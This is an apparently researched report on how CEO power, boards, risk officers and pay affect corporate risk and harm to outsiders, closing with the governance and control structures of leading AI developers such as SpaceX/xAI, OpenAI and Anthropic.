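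The improvement may have come from changes in CEO pay rather than from boardroom debate. Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes*, found that the companies most affected by the new rules also cut the proportion of CEO pay that came in shares by 30–60%. A CEO with less to gain from a rising share price might invest less even if directors raised no objections. They also found no sign that the rules reduced excessive pay or made boards more willing to replace CEOs, as one would expect if directors had become much tougher.

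Gong and colleagues used the same reforms and got an apparently opposite result, that powerful CEOs' acquisitions produced *larger* market reactions after the reforms. Their estimate was shaky, but both findings can be true if independent directors hold back reckless CEOs and push timid ones to take more risk.

The rules also do the least to restrain CEOs who control a large share of the votes. US stock exchanges don't require a majority-independent board if one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Many such companies appoint independent directors anyway, and Adams and Ferreira found that outsiders filled 77% of board seats at dual-class companies when they listed, compared with 81% at others. But a director whom the founder can remove at any time is independent in a weaker sense than the one Banerjee and colleagues tested.

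### Boards and acquisitions

Directors have an unusually clear chance to intervene in large acquisitions, because the board normally has to approve them. Kolasinski and Li (2013), in *Can Strong Boards and Trading Their Own Firm's Stock Help CEOs Make Better Decisions?*, tested whether boards use that chance well.

Kolasinski and Li first needed a measure of overconfidence that didn't depend on options. They looked for CEOs who bought, on the open market, shares in their own company that then returned less over the next 180 days than those of companies of similar size. US law makes insiders give up any profit from buying and selling within six months, so a CEO trading on good information will want to hold for at least that long. Most insider purchases beat the market, so a CEO whose purchase does worse has apparently overestimated the company. Kolasinski and Li classed that CEO as overconfident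 for the two years before the purchase. CEOs whose purchases did well served as a comparison group whose confidence was justified.

In the 2011 version of the study, Kolasinski and Li classed CEOs as overconfident in fewer than 7% of company-years. In their broadest sample, which covers most listed US companies from 1988 to 2006, overconfident CEOs had 34% higher odds of making an acquisition and about twice the odds of buying a company in a different industry. Among the larger companies with data on boards, investors reacted about 1.5 percentage points worse to overconfident CEOs' acquisitions than to others. CEOs with justified confidence also bought more companies, but not in different industries, and investors didn't react especially badly.

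Kolasinski and Li defined a strong board as one with 4 to 12 members, most of them outsiders. Using 15,219 company-years from 1996 to 2006, they found that CEO overconfidence increased acquisitions less at companies with strong boards, particularly acquisitions of companies in other industries. Strong boards had no such effect on CEOs whose confidence was justified.

A second approver can easily block good projects as well as bad ones, but these boards seem to have blocked mainly bad ones, as the powerful boards in the study by Tang and colleagues did. Perhaps directors can recognise unfounded enthusiasm, or perhaps acquisitions in unrelated industries are just an easy mistake to spot.

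The measure relies on hindsight, a weakness that bears directly on this result. A bad acquisition can depress the share price for years, and at companies that made acquisitions, the typical overconfident CEO bought the losing shares about 570 days after the deal. If investors were still disappointed with the acquisition then, the CEO would count as overconfident *because* the acquisition was bad. Kolasinski and Li control for later share returns when they study investors' reactions, which reduces the problem there, but their comparison of boards remains open to this objection.

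In the same data, personal losses acted as a different restraint. After CEOs had lost money on their own shares, investors no longer reacted unusually badly to their acquisitions, and these CEOs became less likely than the average CEO to buy companies in other industries. Billett and Qian found the reverse pattern, in which CEOs seemed to become overconfident after successful deals. Both results suggest that CEOs learn from experience and that what they learn depends on what happened to them. But a personal loss within six months is unusually clear feedback, whereas most strategic mistakes take years to show, and by then it is easy to attribute them to other people.

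Kolasinski and Li also cite a 2010 study by Campbell and colleagues in which independent boards were more likely to fire overconfident CEOs. A board that can credibly threaten to fire the CEO may more easily win an argument about an acquisition.

### Risk officers with standing

Independent directors meet a few times a year and learn most of what they know about the company from its executives, so they can't object to a danger nobody has told them about. Banks try to solve this with a chief risk officer, a senior executive whose job is to add up the risks different parts of the bank are taking and to object when the total is too high.

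The risk officer's rank matters because colleagues often have reasons to ignore the officer's warnings. Suppose a trading desk earns $200 million a year from a position that has a 2% chance each year of losing $15 billion. The expected loss is $300 million a year, more than the desk earns, but the position will most likely make money for decades. The traders collect bonuses in every good year, and the CEO may too. A junior risk manager who wants to close the position has to argue with richer, more senior people who appear to be right because the position has made money so far.

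Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tried to measure whether risk officers at large US banks had enough standing to win such arguments. Their Risk Management Index, built mainly from public filings, combines several facts about the risk officer and the board committee that oversees risk.

| What the score includes | Why it might matter |
|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer | Someone is responsible for the total |
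| The officer is one of the bank's executive officers | The officer is present when executives make decisions |
| The officer is among the five highest-paid executives | The bank treats the officer as a senior colleague |
| The officer's pay relative to the CEO's | The officer may be harder to overrule |
| A director on the risk committee has banking or finance experience | Someone on the board can understand the warnings |
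| The risk committee meets more often than at other banks | The board hears the warnings in time |

Each item's weight in the score depends on how closely it moved with the others, so the score reflects what the items have in common. Like the CEO pay slice, the score uses pay to measure power, but the power of someone who might say no to the CEO.

One of their main outcomes was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 days). Tail risk suits the question better than ordinary volatility because a risk officer's main purpose is to prevent disasters.

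Banks with higher scores before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, better operating results and better share returns during it. Ellul and Yerramilli found this in a 2010 version of their paper, which compared 74 large banks' scores from 2006 with their results in 2007 and 2008. The high scorers had also held fewer mortgage-backed securities and other risky trading assets before the crisis. That is useful evidence about how they avoided the losses, since a bank that was merely lucky would have had no reason to hold fewer of these assets. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

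Some evidence suggests that a risk officer's standing is what counts. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2011) found that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported directly to the board instead of to the CEO. An officer who reports only to the CEO may be warning the person least willing to listen.

### Strong controls or cautious banks

A bank that dislikes risk will probably hire a senior risk officer and also avoid dangerous mortgages, so the officer might have made no difference. This is possible even though the scores came first, because a bank's culture may have been cautious long before 2006.

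Ellul and Yerramilli partly address this by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes any trait that stays the same, such as a permanently cautious culture. Banks took less risk when their scores were higher. The result held when they used a method that allows for past risk to affect present controls. But these methods can't remove the effect of a change in attitude. If a new CEO or a frightening loss makes a bank more careful, it may promote its risk officer and sell its riskiest assets at about the same time. The bias could also run the other way, because a bank planning to expand into riskier business has more need of a strong risk officer.

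The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a more direct test possible. It led to rules that required banks with more than $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, compares banks that had to change with banks that didn't. It finds no evidence that either requirement reduced risk.

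This evidence seriously challenges the view that risk officers themselves made banks safer. It comes from a change that banks didn't choose, so a cautious culture can't explain the result. The simplest conclusion is that careful banks appointed strong risk officers and would have been careful without them.

But the two studies don't test quite the same thing. Ellul and Yerramilli's score depends heavily on rank and pay, while the law could only require that someone hold the job and report to the right people. A bank that opposes the rule can appoint an officer and ignore the advice, a possibility raised in both studies. An effect is also harder to find after 2010, because regulators were watching every large bank closely and requiring more capital, which left less recklessness to prevent. Nor did a crisis on the scale of 2008 reveal which banks were still exposed.

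The evidence therefore supports treating a senior, well-connected risk officer as a sign of a safer bank, but it gives little reason to expect that creating the post will make a reckless bank safe. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the officer reduces risk only if the bank won't go ahead with a project without the officer's approval. If the CEO can overrule or replace the officer at will, the CEO's approval is still the only one needed.

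## When the harm falls on people outside the boardroom

Directors, shareholders and risk officers have reason to stop a CEO from losing the company's money, but less reason to object to a plan that benefits the company but harms its workers, customers or neighbours. Most studies of CEO power can't detect that harm because they rely on share prices and profits, which reflect it only if the company has to pay for it.

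### Two reasons to take a harmful risk

Suppose a project has a 90% chance of earning $10 million and a 10% chance of causing $120 million of damage, of which the company pays $20 million and other people bear $100 million. The company's expected gain is $7 million (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20), so a CEO who knows the exact odds and works faithfully for shareholders will go ahead. The expected result for society as a whole, including the company, is a loss of $3 million (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 120 = −3).

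The usual remedy is liability, which makes the company pay for all the harm it causes. A CEO who knows the odds would then expect to lose $3 million and would cancel the project. But a CEO who thinks the chance of damage is only 5% would expect to gain 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 120 = $3.5 million.

| What the company pays if the damage happens | CEO who knows the risk is 10% | CEO who thinks the risk is 5% |
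|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Expects to gain $7 million, goes ahead | Expects to gain $8.5 million, goes ahead |
| $120 million | Expects to lose $3 million, cancels | Expects to gain $3.5 million, goes ahead |

Liability alone therefore doesn't correct a mistaken probability. A court could deter the overconfident CEO by charging more than the damage, but here it would have to charge over $190 million, which would also stop better-informed CEOs from starting worthwhile projects. Many companies also couldn't pay that much. If this one is worth $50 million, it can't lose more than that, and even a CEO who knows the odds would expect to gain $4 million by going ahead.

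Sharing power can correct a CEO's mistaken estimate of the risk, but this protects outsiders only if the company is liable for enough of the harm. With full liability, the project looks profitable if the estimated risk is below 7.7%. Suppose the CEO believes the risk is 5% and four colleagues know that it is 10%. If all five opinions count equally, their joint estimate is 9% and they cancel the project. If the CEO's opinion has 60% of the weight, the estimate is 7% and they go ahead. But if the company pays only $20 million, the project looks profitable at any risk below 33%, so they approve it under either weighting, as would a board with perfect judgement and no dominant member.

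Researchers can study these effects only where harm happens often enough to compare companies. Suppose a type of disaster strikes one company in 1,000 each year, but two in 1,000 where the CEO is dominant. Researchers who followed 100 companies of each kind for ten years would see, on average, two disasters at the companies with dominant CEOs and one at the others, and couldn't distinguish that difference from chance. The evidence below therefore mostly concerns injuries, product recalls and bad loans.

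### Overconfidence and workplace safety

Two studies of overconfident CEOs and workplace safety reach opposite conclusions. *Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?* (Chen, Ofosu and colleagues, 2023) found higher injury rates at companies with overconfident CEOs. *Safety First!* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, 2021) found fewer accidents at such companies.

| | Chen and colleagues | Banerjee and colleagues |
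|---|---|---|
| What they measured | Injury rates | Number of accidents, in total and per employee |
| Result under overconfident CEOs | More injuries | Fewer accidents |
| Their explanation | Heavier workloads and a poor safety culture | More spending on equipment and research |
| Where the link was stronger | Headquarters makes more of the decisions; more employees leave | Accident-prone industries; less spare cash; weaker state labour laws |
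| Where the link was weaker | Strong unions; effective corporate governance | Strong unions; after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms |

Both explanations are plausible. A CEO who overestimates what the company can achieve may set targets that workers can meet only by rushing. The same CEO may also replace old machines sooner than is financially prudent, and new machines are generally safer.

Banerjee and colleagues report about 2.4% fewer accidents under overconfident CEOs, and 4.4% fewer in accident-prone industries. When a company replaced a CEO who wasn't overconfident with one who was, accidents fell by about 6%. Their data covered about 20,700 company-years from 1994 to 2015, and they identified overconfident CEOs mainly by the options they held.

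These percentages are misleading because the equation uses the logarithm of one plus the annual number of accidents. At a company with no accidents, that sum is 1, and 2.4% of it is about one accident every 40 years. The average company had only 0.29 accidents a year, so the reduction is closer to 8% of the average. As a check, Banerjee and colleagues also used a model designed for counts of rare events, and its estimate implies about 55% fewer accidents. Both methods show a reduction, but their estimates differ too much for either to be a good guide to its size.

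The idea that investment explains the result also has problems. Banerjee and colleagues found that the link with overconfidence shrank when they controlled for spending on research or equipment, which suggests that some of the effect comes from investment. But in their main equation, companies that spent more on buildings and equipment relative to sales had more accidents. This may be because companies with a lot of machinery both spend more and have more that can go wrong, rather than because new equipment is dangerous, but it still makes it harder to credit such spending with the improvement.

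They also argue that overconfident CEOs keep investing when money is short, and they found fewer accidents only at companies outside the top quarter by free cash flow. Malmendier and Tate's theory predicts nearly the opposite, that overconfident CEOs cut back more than others when cash runs out. A simpler explanation is that the option measure tends to pick out CEOs of thriving companies, which can afford to be safer whoever runs them.

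The two studies may both be right, because they probably count different things. An average of 0.29 accidents a year is far too low to include the ordinary cuts, falls and strained backs at a large company, so the accidents counted must be rarer and presumably more serious. Heavier workloads could cause more everyday injuries while newer plants had fewer serious accidents. More than three-quarters of company-years had no accidents, so a few companies with many accidents strongly influence the results.

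In both studies, CEO overconfidence had a weaker effect where unions or corporate governance were stronger. Chen and colleagues found that it did less harm where unions were strong or governance was effective. Banerjee and colleagues found that the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms reduced its benefit, and that there was no benefit where unions were strong. Unions and directors may limit how much the CEO's own beliefs affect the workplace, whether those beliefs help workers or hurt them.

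### Power and workplace safety

A confident CEO may have little power, so these results don't show whether power itself endangers workers. *Ruthless Exploiters or Ethical Guardians of the Workforce?* (2021) examines CEO power using 31,924 yearly records from individual US workplaces between 2002 and 2011. Workplaces whose CEOs had more structural power had fewer injuries and illnesses, and their workers missed fewer days. Injuries were also less common under CEOs with more expert power, but more common under those with more ownership power.

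The proposed explanation for the main result is that CEOs benefit personally from a good safety record, and powerful ones are better at making employees take safety seriously. The gap in injuries between workplaces near headquarters and distant ones was also smaller under structurally powerful CEOs, which fits the idea that their instructions reach further. Chen and colleagues found that overconfidence did more damage where headquarters made more of the decisions. Both findings could be true if central control spreads a CEO's attitude to safety, good or bad, through the company.

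The ownership result matters most for founders. A hired CEO gains little from running a production line faster and may lose their reputation if someone dies, while a CEO who owns a third of the company receives a third of the extra profit. This is the first problem in the example above, where the people who decide receive the gains and others bear most of the harm.

In *Doctoral thesis*, a 2021 press release from Hanken School of Economics, Fredrik Huhtamäki argues that Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos, whose companies had attracted criticism over safety, are not representative of powerful CEOs. They may be unrepresentative of powerful CEOs in general, but both owned large stakes in their companies, and CEOs with ownership power are the group for which injuries were higher.

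A CEO's personal attitude to danger also appears to affect workers. Claims Journal (2026) describes a study of more than 500 CEOs of large US companies from 2002 to 2011. The researchers identified the tenth of CEOs who had lived, between the ages of five and 15, in the counties with the most damage from natural disasters. Companies run by these CEOs had almost 24% fewer injuries. Reverse causation is unlikely, because a company's performance can't affect where its CEO lived as a child. But the group included only about 50 CEOs, so a few unusually safe companies could account for much of the difference.

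### Stock options and product recalls

Boards often give CEOs options to make them bolder. A CEO gains from options when the share price rises, but loses nothing more on them once the price falls below the exercise price. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, examined whether some of that boldness harms customers. They used data from 2004 to 2011 on 386 CEOs of listed companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. When options made up more of a CEO's pay over two years, the company was more likely to recall a product in the following year, and had more recalls.

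Wowak and colleagues think that CEOs with many options favour speed over thoroughness, which leads to more mistakes in designing, making and distributing products. They use the number of options the board grants to measure an incentive, whereas Malmendier and Tate use how long the CEO keeps options to measure a belief.

The link was weaker for founders and for CEOs who had served longer. In a university article, Gilroy (2015) quotes Adam Wowak as saying that founders were "more or less immune", perhaps because they care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. A University of South Carolina summary (2015) describes the link only as weaker for founders.

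This means that giving founders more options affects the number of recalls less than giving them to other chief executives does, not that founders' companies have fewer recalls. Founders may have purer motives, but a simpler explanation is that someone who already owns $500 million of shares has little reason to change course for another $5 million of options, however greedy or careful they are.

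Recalls are also an ambiguous measure of harm. A company that recalls a product at the first sign of trouble may protect its customers better than one that waits until a regulator forces it to. Companies that pay mostly in options may also be growing quickly and launching many new products, which would lead to more recalls under any pay scheme.

### Subprime lending

The financial crisis that began in 2007 hurt far more people than any product recall. Many researchers trace it to subprime mortgages, home loans to people with low credit ratings. US lenders issued $65 billion of these loans in 1997 and $665 billion in 2005.

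Lenders passed much of the risk of these loans to other people. *Did Board Configuration Matter?* (Muller-Kahle and Lewellyn, 2011) describes how they accepted borrowers with poor credit and little proof of income, and used low introductory rates to help them qualify. Financial companies then bundled the loans and sold them to investors, who couldn't judge how risky they were. When borrowers' payments rose and many defaulted, the losses spread through the financial system. One estimate was that 3.6 million US homeowners would lose their homes. By 2008, US financial institutions faced estimated losses of up to $300 billion.

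Lewellyn and Muller-Kahle (2012), in *CEO Power and Risk Taking*, tested whether powerful CEOs were more likely to choose subprime lending. Using data from 1997 to 2005, they matched 37 financial companies that specialised in subprime loans with 37 similar companies that did not. The specialists tended to have more powerful CEOs. In a companion study of boards, they found that the specialists' directors had less experience on the board and more seats on other boards, and that fewer of them were women. Newer and busier directors may find it harder to challenge a CEO's plan.

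This is some of the most direct evidence linking CEO power to a decision that hurt the public. Lewellyn and Muller-Kahle list homeowners, communities and depositors among those harmed. But they chose to study subprime lending because it ended in disaster. Powerful CEOs may be equally drawn to unusual risks that turn out well for everyone, and a study of one disaster can't show whether they are. The direction of cause is also uncertain. If many subprime specialists were young companies still run by their founders, their CEOs would count as powerful for reasons unrelated to the company's choice of business.

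Pathan's study of large US banks covered almost the same years and found that banks took *less* risk when the CEO had more control over the board. The two studies included different companies, but the timing may also matter. Before 2007, house prices were rising and few subprime loans had gone bad. A bank with many of these loans could have steady profits and a steady share price, so researchers who measured risk by volatility would have classed it as safe. Lewellyn and Muller-Kahle avoided this problem by looking at what the companies sold.

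### Bank CEOs who lost their own money

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people blamed bankers' pay for rewarding short-term profits and leaving other people with the losses. Requiring CEOs to hold shares in their own banks may not fix this. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) studied 95 US bank CEOs and found that most already did before the crisis. At the end of 2006, their shares and options were typically worth about eight times their annual pay. James Cayne's stake in Bear Stearns was worth over $1 billion and Richard Fuld's in Lehman Brothers over $900 million, yet both banks collapsed in 2008.

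The average CEO lost $31.5 million on shares by the end of 2008, about half of what they had been worth two years earlier. A few enormous losses raised that average, and the median loss was $5.1 million. CEOs could have avoided most of these losses by selling early, but more than three-quarters of them reported no sales. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also looked for transactions that would have protected CEOs against a falling share price and found none, so the CEOs apparently didn't see the crash coming.

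Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks tended to do worse in the financial crisis when their CEOs had more to gain from a rise in the share price. They measured how much each CEO would gain if the bank's share price rose by 1%. When a CEO had about 4.7 times as much to gain, the bank's share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 were 9.6 percentage points lower. Return on equity was also lower, and both results held when investment banks were excluded. After controlling for other differences, Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no clear link between worse performance and either cash bonuses or options.

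The boom before the crisis could explain part of this pattern. Banks that had gained most from risky mortgages may have had the most valuable shares in 2006, which would make their CEOs' stakes large and the later falls in their share prices steep. Fahlenbrach and Stulz controlled for share returns in 2006 but not for the whole boom. When they measured the CEO's stake as a percentage of the bank instead of in dollars, it had no clear link with share returns. The evidence that large stakes failed to protect banks is stronger than the evidence that they made banks riskier.

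Some economists still think pay was to blame. *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* describes the "managerial incentives hypothesis", that pay schemes led executives to take excessive risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders. A CEO who loses $30 million in a crash still comes out ahead if the same risks had already earned them $100 million in bonuses and share sales. Fahlenbrach and Stulz acknowledge that executives had received large sums this way, but they calculate losses only from the end of 2006. Even so, a CEO who knew a crash was coming would have had good reason to sell their shares.

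Both problems from the first example were probably present at these banks. Bank shareholders don't bear all the losses from risky loans, so a CEO who does what shareholders want may take more risk than is good for everyone else. Of the 98 banks in the original sample, 54 received money from the government's main rescue programme. The CEOs also seem to have underestimated the risk, even though it threatened their own fortunes. Making them own more shares would not have solved either problem and might have made the first one worse.

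Powerful CEOs can increase risk even in organisations without shareholders, so pressure from shareholders may not be the main problem. Galema et al. (2012), in *Do Powerful CEOs determine Microfinance Performance?*, studied 280 institutions that make small loans, usually to poor people. Powerful CEOs had more freedom at the nonprofit lenders than at the other kinds. They made more extreme decisions there, which increased risk, and their institutions performed worse. The study covers the lenders' results and not what happened to borrowers, but it suggests that a charitable purpose doesn't replace the need for someone who can overrule the CEO.

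### Doing more good and more harm

Companies sometimes point to their good works as evidence that they can be trusted. In *CEO Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility and Irresponsibility*, Ozgen, Sim and colleagues (2026) pooled 420 studies to see whether the kinds of CEO who lead companies to do good also lead them to avoid harm. Responsibility here includes environmental programmes and community work. Stevens News' *Are CEO Characteristics Related to a Company's Social Impact?* describes irresponsibility as behaviour that may harm society or people with a stake in the company.

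Companies that did more responsible things also tended to do more irresponsible ones, with a moderate correlation. Most of the CEO characteristics in the analysis were linked to responsibility, but their links to irresponsibility were less consistent.

| CEO characteristic | Responsible behaviour | Irresponsible behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| More narcissistic | More | More |
| Longer in office | Less | Less |
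| More educated | More | No clear link |
| Politically liberal | More | Less |

The finding on narcissism resembles Chatterjee and Hambrick's finding of extreme company performance. A CEO who wants attention may start a large charitable programme and also push a risky product onto the market. But a narcissistic CEO may also attract more press coverage. If researchers learn about good and bad behaviour from the press, the company could score higher on both without behaving differently.

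Consistent with the result for time in office, companies with long-serving CEOs had fewer accidents in Banerjee and colleagues' data, and the link between options and recalls was weaker under such CEOs. Like the earlier findings on tenure, these results give little sign that power steadily damages judgement, at least among CEOs whom boards can dismiss.

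## Who holds decision-making power at frontier AI developers

Most of the CEOs in the studies so far had boards that could dismiss them, but some CEOs of frontier AI developers don't. At one of the five leading US developers, only the CEO can remove the CEO, and at another, a trust with no financial stake chooses most of the directors. All five except Alphabet have a founder as CEO, and founder-led companies had the most variable results in the 1990s.

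| Company | CEO | Chair | Other executives on the board | Who controls the votes | Who can remove the CEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk, founder | Musk | Gwynne Shotwell, president | Musk | Only Musk |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, founder | Zuckerberg | None | Zuckerberg | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace the directors |
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | Sundar Pichai, hired | John Hennessy, independent | None, apart from founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Page and Brin together | The board, but Page and Brin can replace the directors |
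| OpenAI | Sam Altman, founder | Bret Taylor, independent | None | A nonprofit foundation, which appoints the directors | The board or, by replacing directors, the foundation |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, founder | Daniela Amodei, founder and president | Daniela Amodei | Seven founders on general matters; a trust elects most directors | The board, most of whose seats the trust fills |

The board members shown for Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI are those at the end of 2025.

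The usual measures of CEO power misrank these people. Adams and colleagues' measure gives one point each for being a founder, being the only insider on the board, and holding combined titles. Musk scores one, as a founder, because Shotwell is also a director and the company has a president. Altman scores two, as a founder and the only executive on the board. He therefore ranks above Musk, even though a board once dismissed him and nobody can dismiss Musk without Musk's consent.

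### SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet

SpaceX became a frontier AI developer in February 2026, when it acquired xAI, which makes the Grok models. xAI had acquired the social network X the year before. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the prospectus for its listing, describes both deals as transactions between companies under common control, meaning that Musk controlled the buyer and the seller in each.

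Musk has more than 80% of SpaceX's votes, but the special rights of Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, protect him even better. Class B holders elect a majority of the directors on their own. Under the terms in the prospectus, only a majority of Class B votes can remove Musk as CEO, chair or director (Davis, 2026, *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?*). Musk held 93.6% of the Class B shares before the listing, according to investingLive (2026).

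If SpaceX paid for acquisitions with enough new Class A shares to reduce Musk's share of all votes to 40%, other shareholders could outvote him on many questions and elect a minority of the board. He would still choose most of the directors, and no one else could remove him. Overseers of several investment funds objected to this in a letter, writing that "as a mathematical matter" Musk can be fired only if he votes against himself (Fortune, 2026).

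SpaceX also plans to use the exemption that allows a controlled company to operate without a majority of independent directors. In April, Wang reported for Reuters that the board would have nine members.

Musk has explained why he wants this much control at another of his companies, Tesla, where each share has one vote and shareholders can outvote him. Adams and Ferreira quote him telling Tesla's investors that he doesn't "feel comfortable building a robot army here" if he could then be ousted on the advice of firms that recommend how shareholders should vote. His argument depends on his replacement being more dangerous than he is. If he had that control and made a serious mistake, nobody could outvote him to correct it.

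Zuckerberg has slightly less formal power at Meta than Musk has at SpaceX. Zuckerberg had 60% of the votes after Meta listed in 2012 and still has an absolute majority, according to Davis. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss him, but he could then elect new directors who would reappoint him. The dismissal could still embarrass him publicly, whereas SpaceX's board can't dismiss Musk without his consent.

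Alphabet is the only one of the five with a hired CEO. Page and Brin together hold just over half the votes, so Pichai runs the company only as long as they are satisfied with him. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and runs Google DeepMind, reports to Pichai and has no comparable voting power. A decision about a frontier model can therefore involve Hassabis, Pichai, Page and Brin. That is more people than at SpaceX, but Page and Brin can overrule the other two if they agree with each other.

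Defenders of founder control often cite Alphabet. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, argue that analysts pressed the company for years to cut spending on projects such as DeepMind, and that the founders could ignore them because of their voting power. The spending put Alphabet at the front of AI development. But Microsoft, which has one vote per share, invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, so ordinary shareholders don't always prevent large bets on AI.

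Although they favour founder control, Sonnenfeld and Tian also concede that the results of dual-class companies resemble a barbell, with some of the greatest successes at one end and spectacular failures at the other. They support this with well-known cases rather than a sample, so it is much weaker evidence than the studies of variability.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still had full legal control of the business. Altman had little formal power for a CEO. He held no shares, did not chair the board, and was one of three executives among its six directors.

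On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who came from outside the company. They also removed Greg Brockman, the president, as chair of the board. They said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

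Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft offered jobs to both men and to anyone who wanted to join them, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Altman was back as CEO within five days. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it. She said that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine it if he found out.

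OpenAI's account rests on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which the company summarised in March 2024 but did not publish in full. WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the previous board had broken down. It concluded that the directors had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require dismissal, and that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances were not the reason for their decision. Altman rejoined the board when OpenAI announced these findings.

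In both accounts, the directors no longer trusted Altman. The accounts differ mainly on whether the directors had good enough reason. They may not conflict on safety, since a director can object to being misled about safety processes without thinking any particular product is dangerous. Outsiders can't judge who was right without the evidence the directors and the law firm saw.

One victory doesn't show that Altman consistently gets his way, but it does show that the board's formal right to replace him was a poor guide to who would win. His power came from employees and an investor, who had no vote. The board couldn't have replaced 700 specialists whom a competitor was ready to hire.

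The employees' motives are unclear, since many admired Altman and many also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors may have lost partly because they were poorly prepared. They never explained the dismissal properly and hadn't agreed on a permanent successor. A board that made a clear public case might have kept the support of more employees.

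### OpenAI's foundation

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint all of the company's directors and remove them at any time. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

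On paper, the foundation can remove Altman by replacing the company's directors and having the new ones dismiss him. But after the reorganisation, almost the same people sat on both boards, including Altman. A second board provides little extra protection if it has to check decisions made by its own members. The foundation's directors also choose their own successors, so no outside shareholder can vote them out.

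The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise nonprofits in their states, negotiated some limits. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety and security committee can stop a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the foundation's board but attended the company's board meetings only as an observer.

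How long these limits will last is uncertain. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure made it hard for the company to list at a good price. Musk went to court to undo the reorganisation and remove Altman. A judge dismissed the case after a jury found that he had sued too late, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

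OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026 but said at the time that it might wait. Primack (2026) reported in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that OpenAI was still private in late October, when Anthropic published its prospectus and looked likely to go public first.

### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). It raised $81.3 billion, compared with $75 billion for SpaceX in June, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. (SpaceX's total later passed $85 billion when its banks used an option to sell extra shares.)

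Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus, describes five kinds of share, which divide control between the founders and a trust.

| Share | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes in total |
| Class F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
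| Class T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters |
| Class N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

General matters include electing the directors the trust doesn't choose. The founders' 50.1% can't fall if the company issues more Class A shares or if the founders sell their own.

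*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each Anthropic founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Since another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, the seven founders together own roughly 10%. After they fulfil their pledges, they will own about 2% of the company and bear about 2% of any loss, but will still have a majority of the general votes.

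The founders control these votes only as a group, which is the main difference from SpaceX. A majority of them must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they can't, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, would need at least two of the other five to form a majority. The Class F share loses its power if the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

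Seven people should make fewer extreme decisions than one. The difference may be small here because all seven left OpenAI and founded a company together, so they probably share many opinions and make many of the same mistakes.

The trust is the more unusual part of the structure. Anthropic announced in 2023 that the trust would have five members with no financial interest in the company, who would gradually gain the power to choose a majority of the board. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who helped design the trust, attributes the idea to the founders' belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful.

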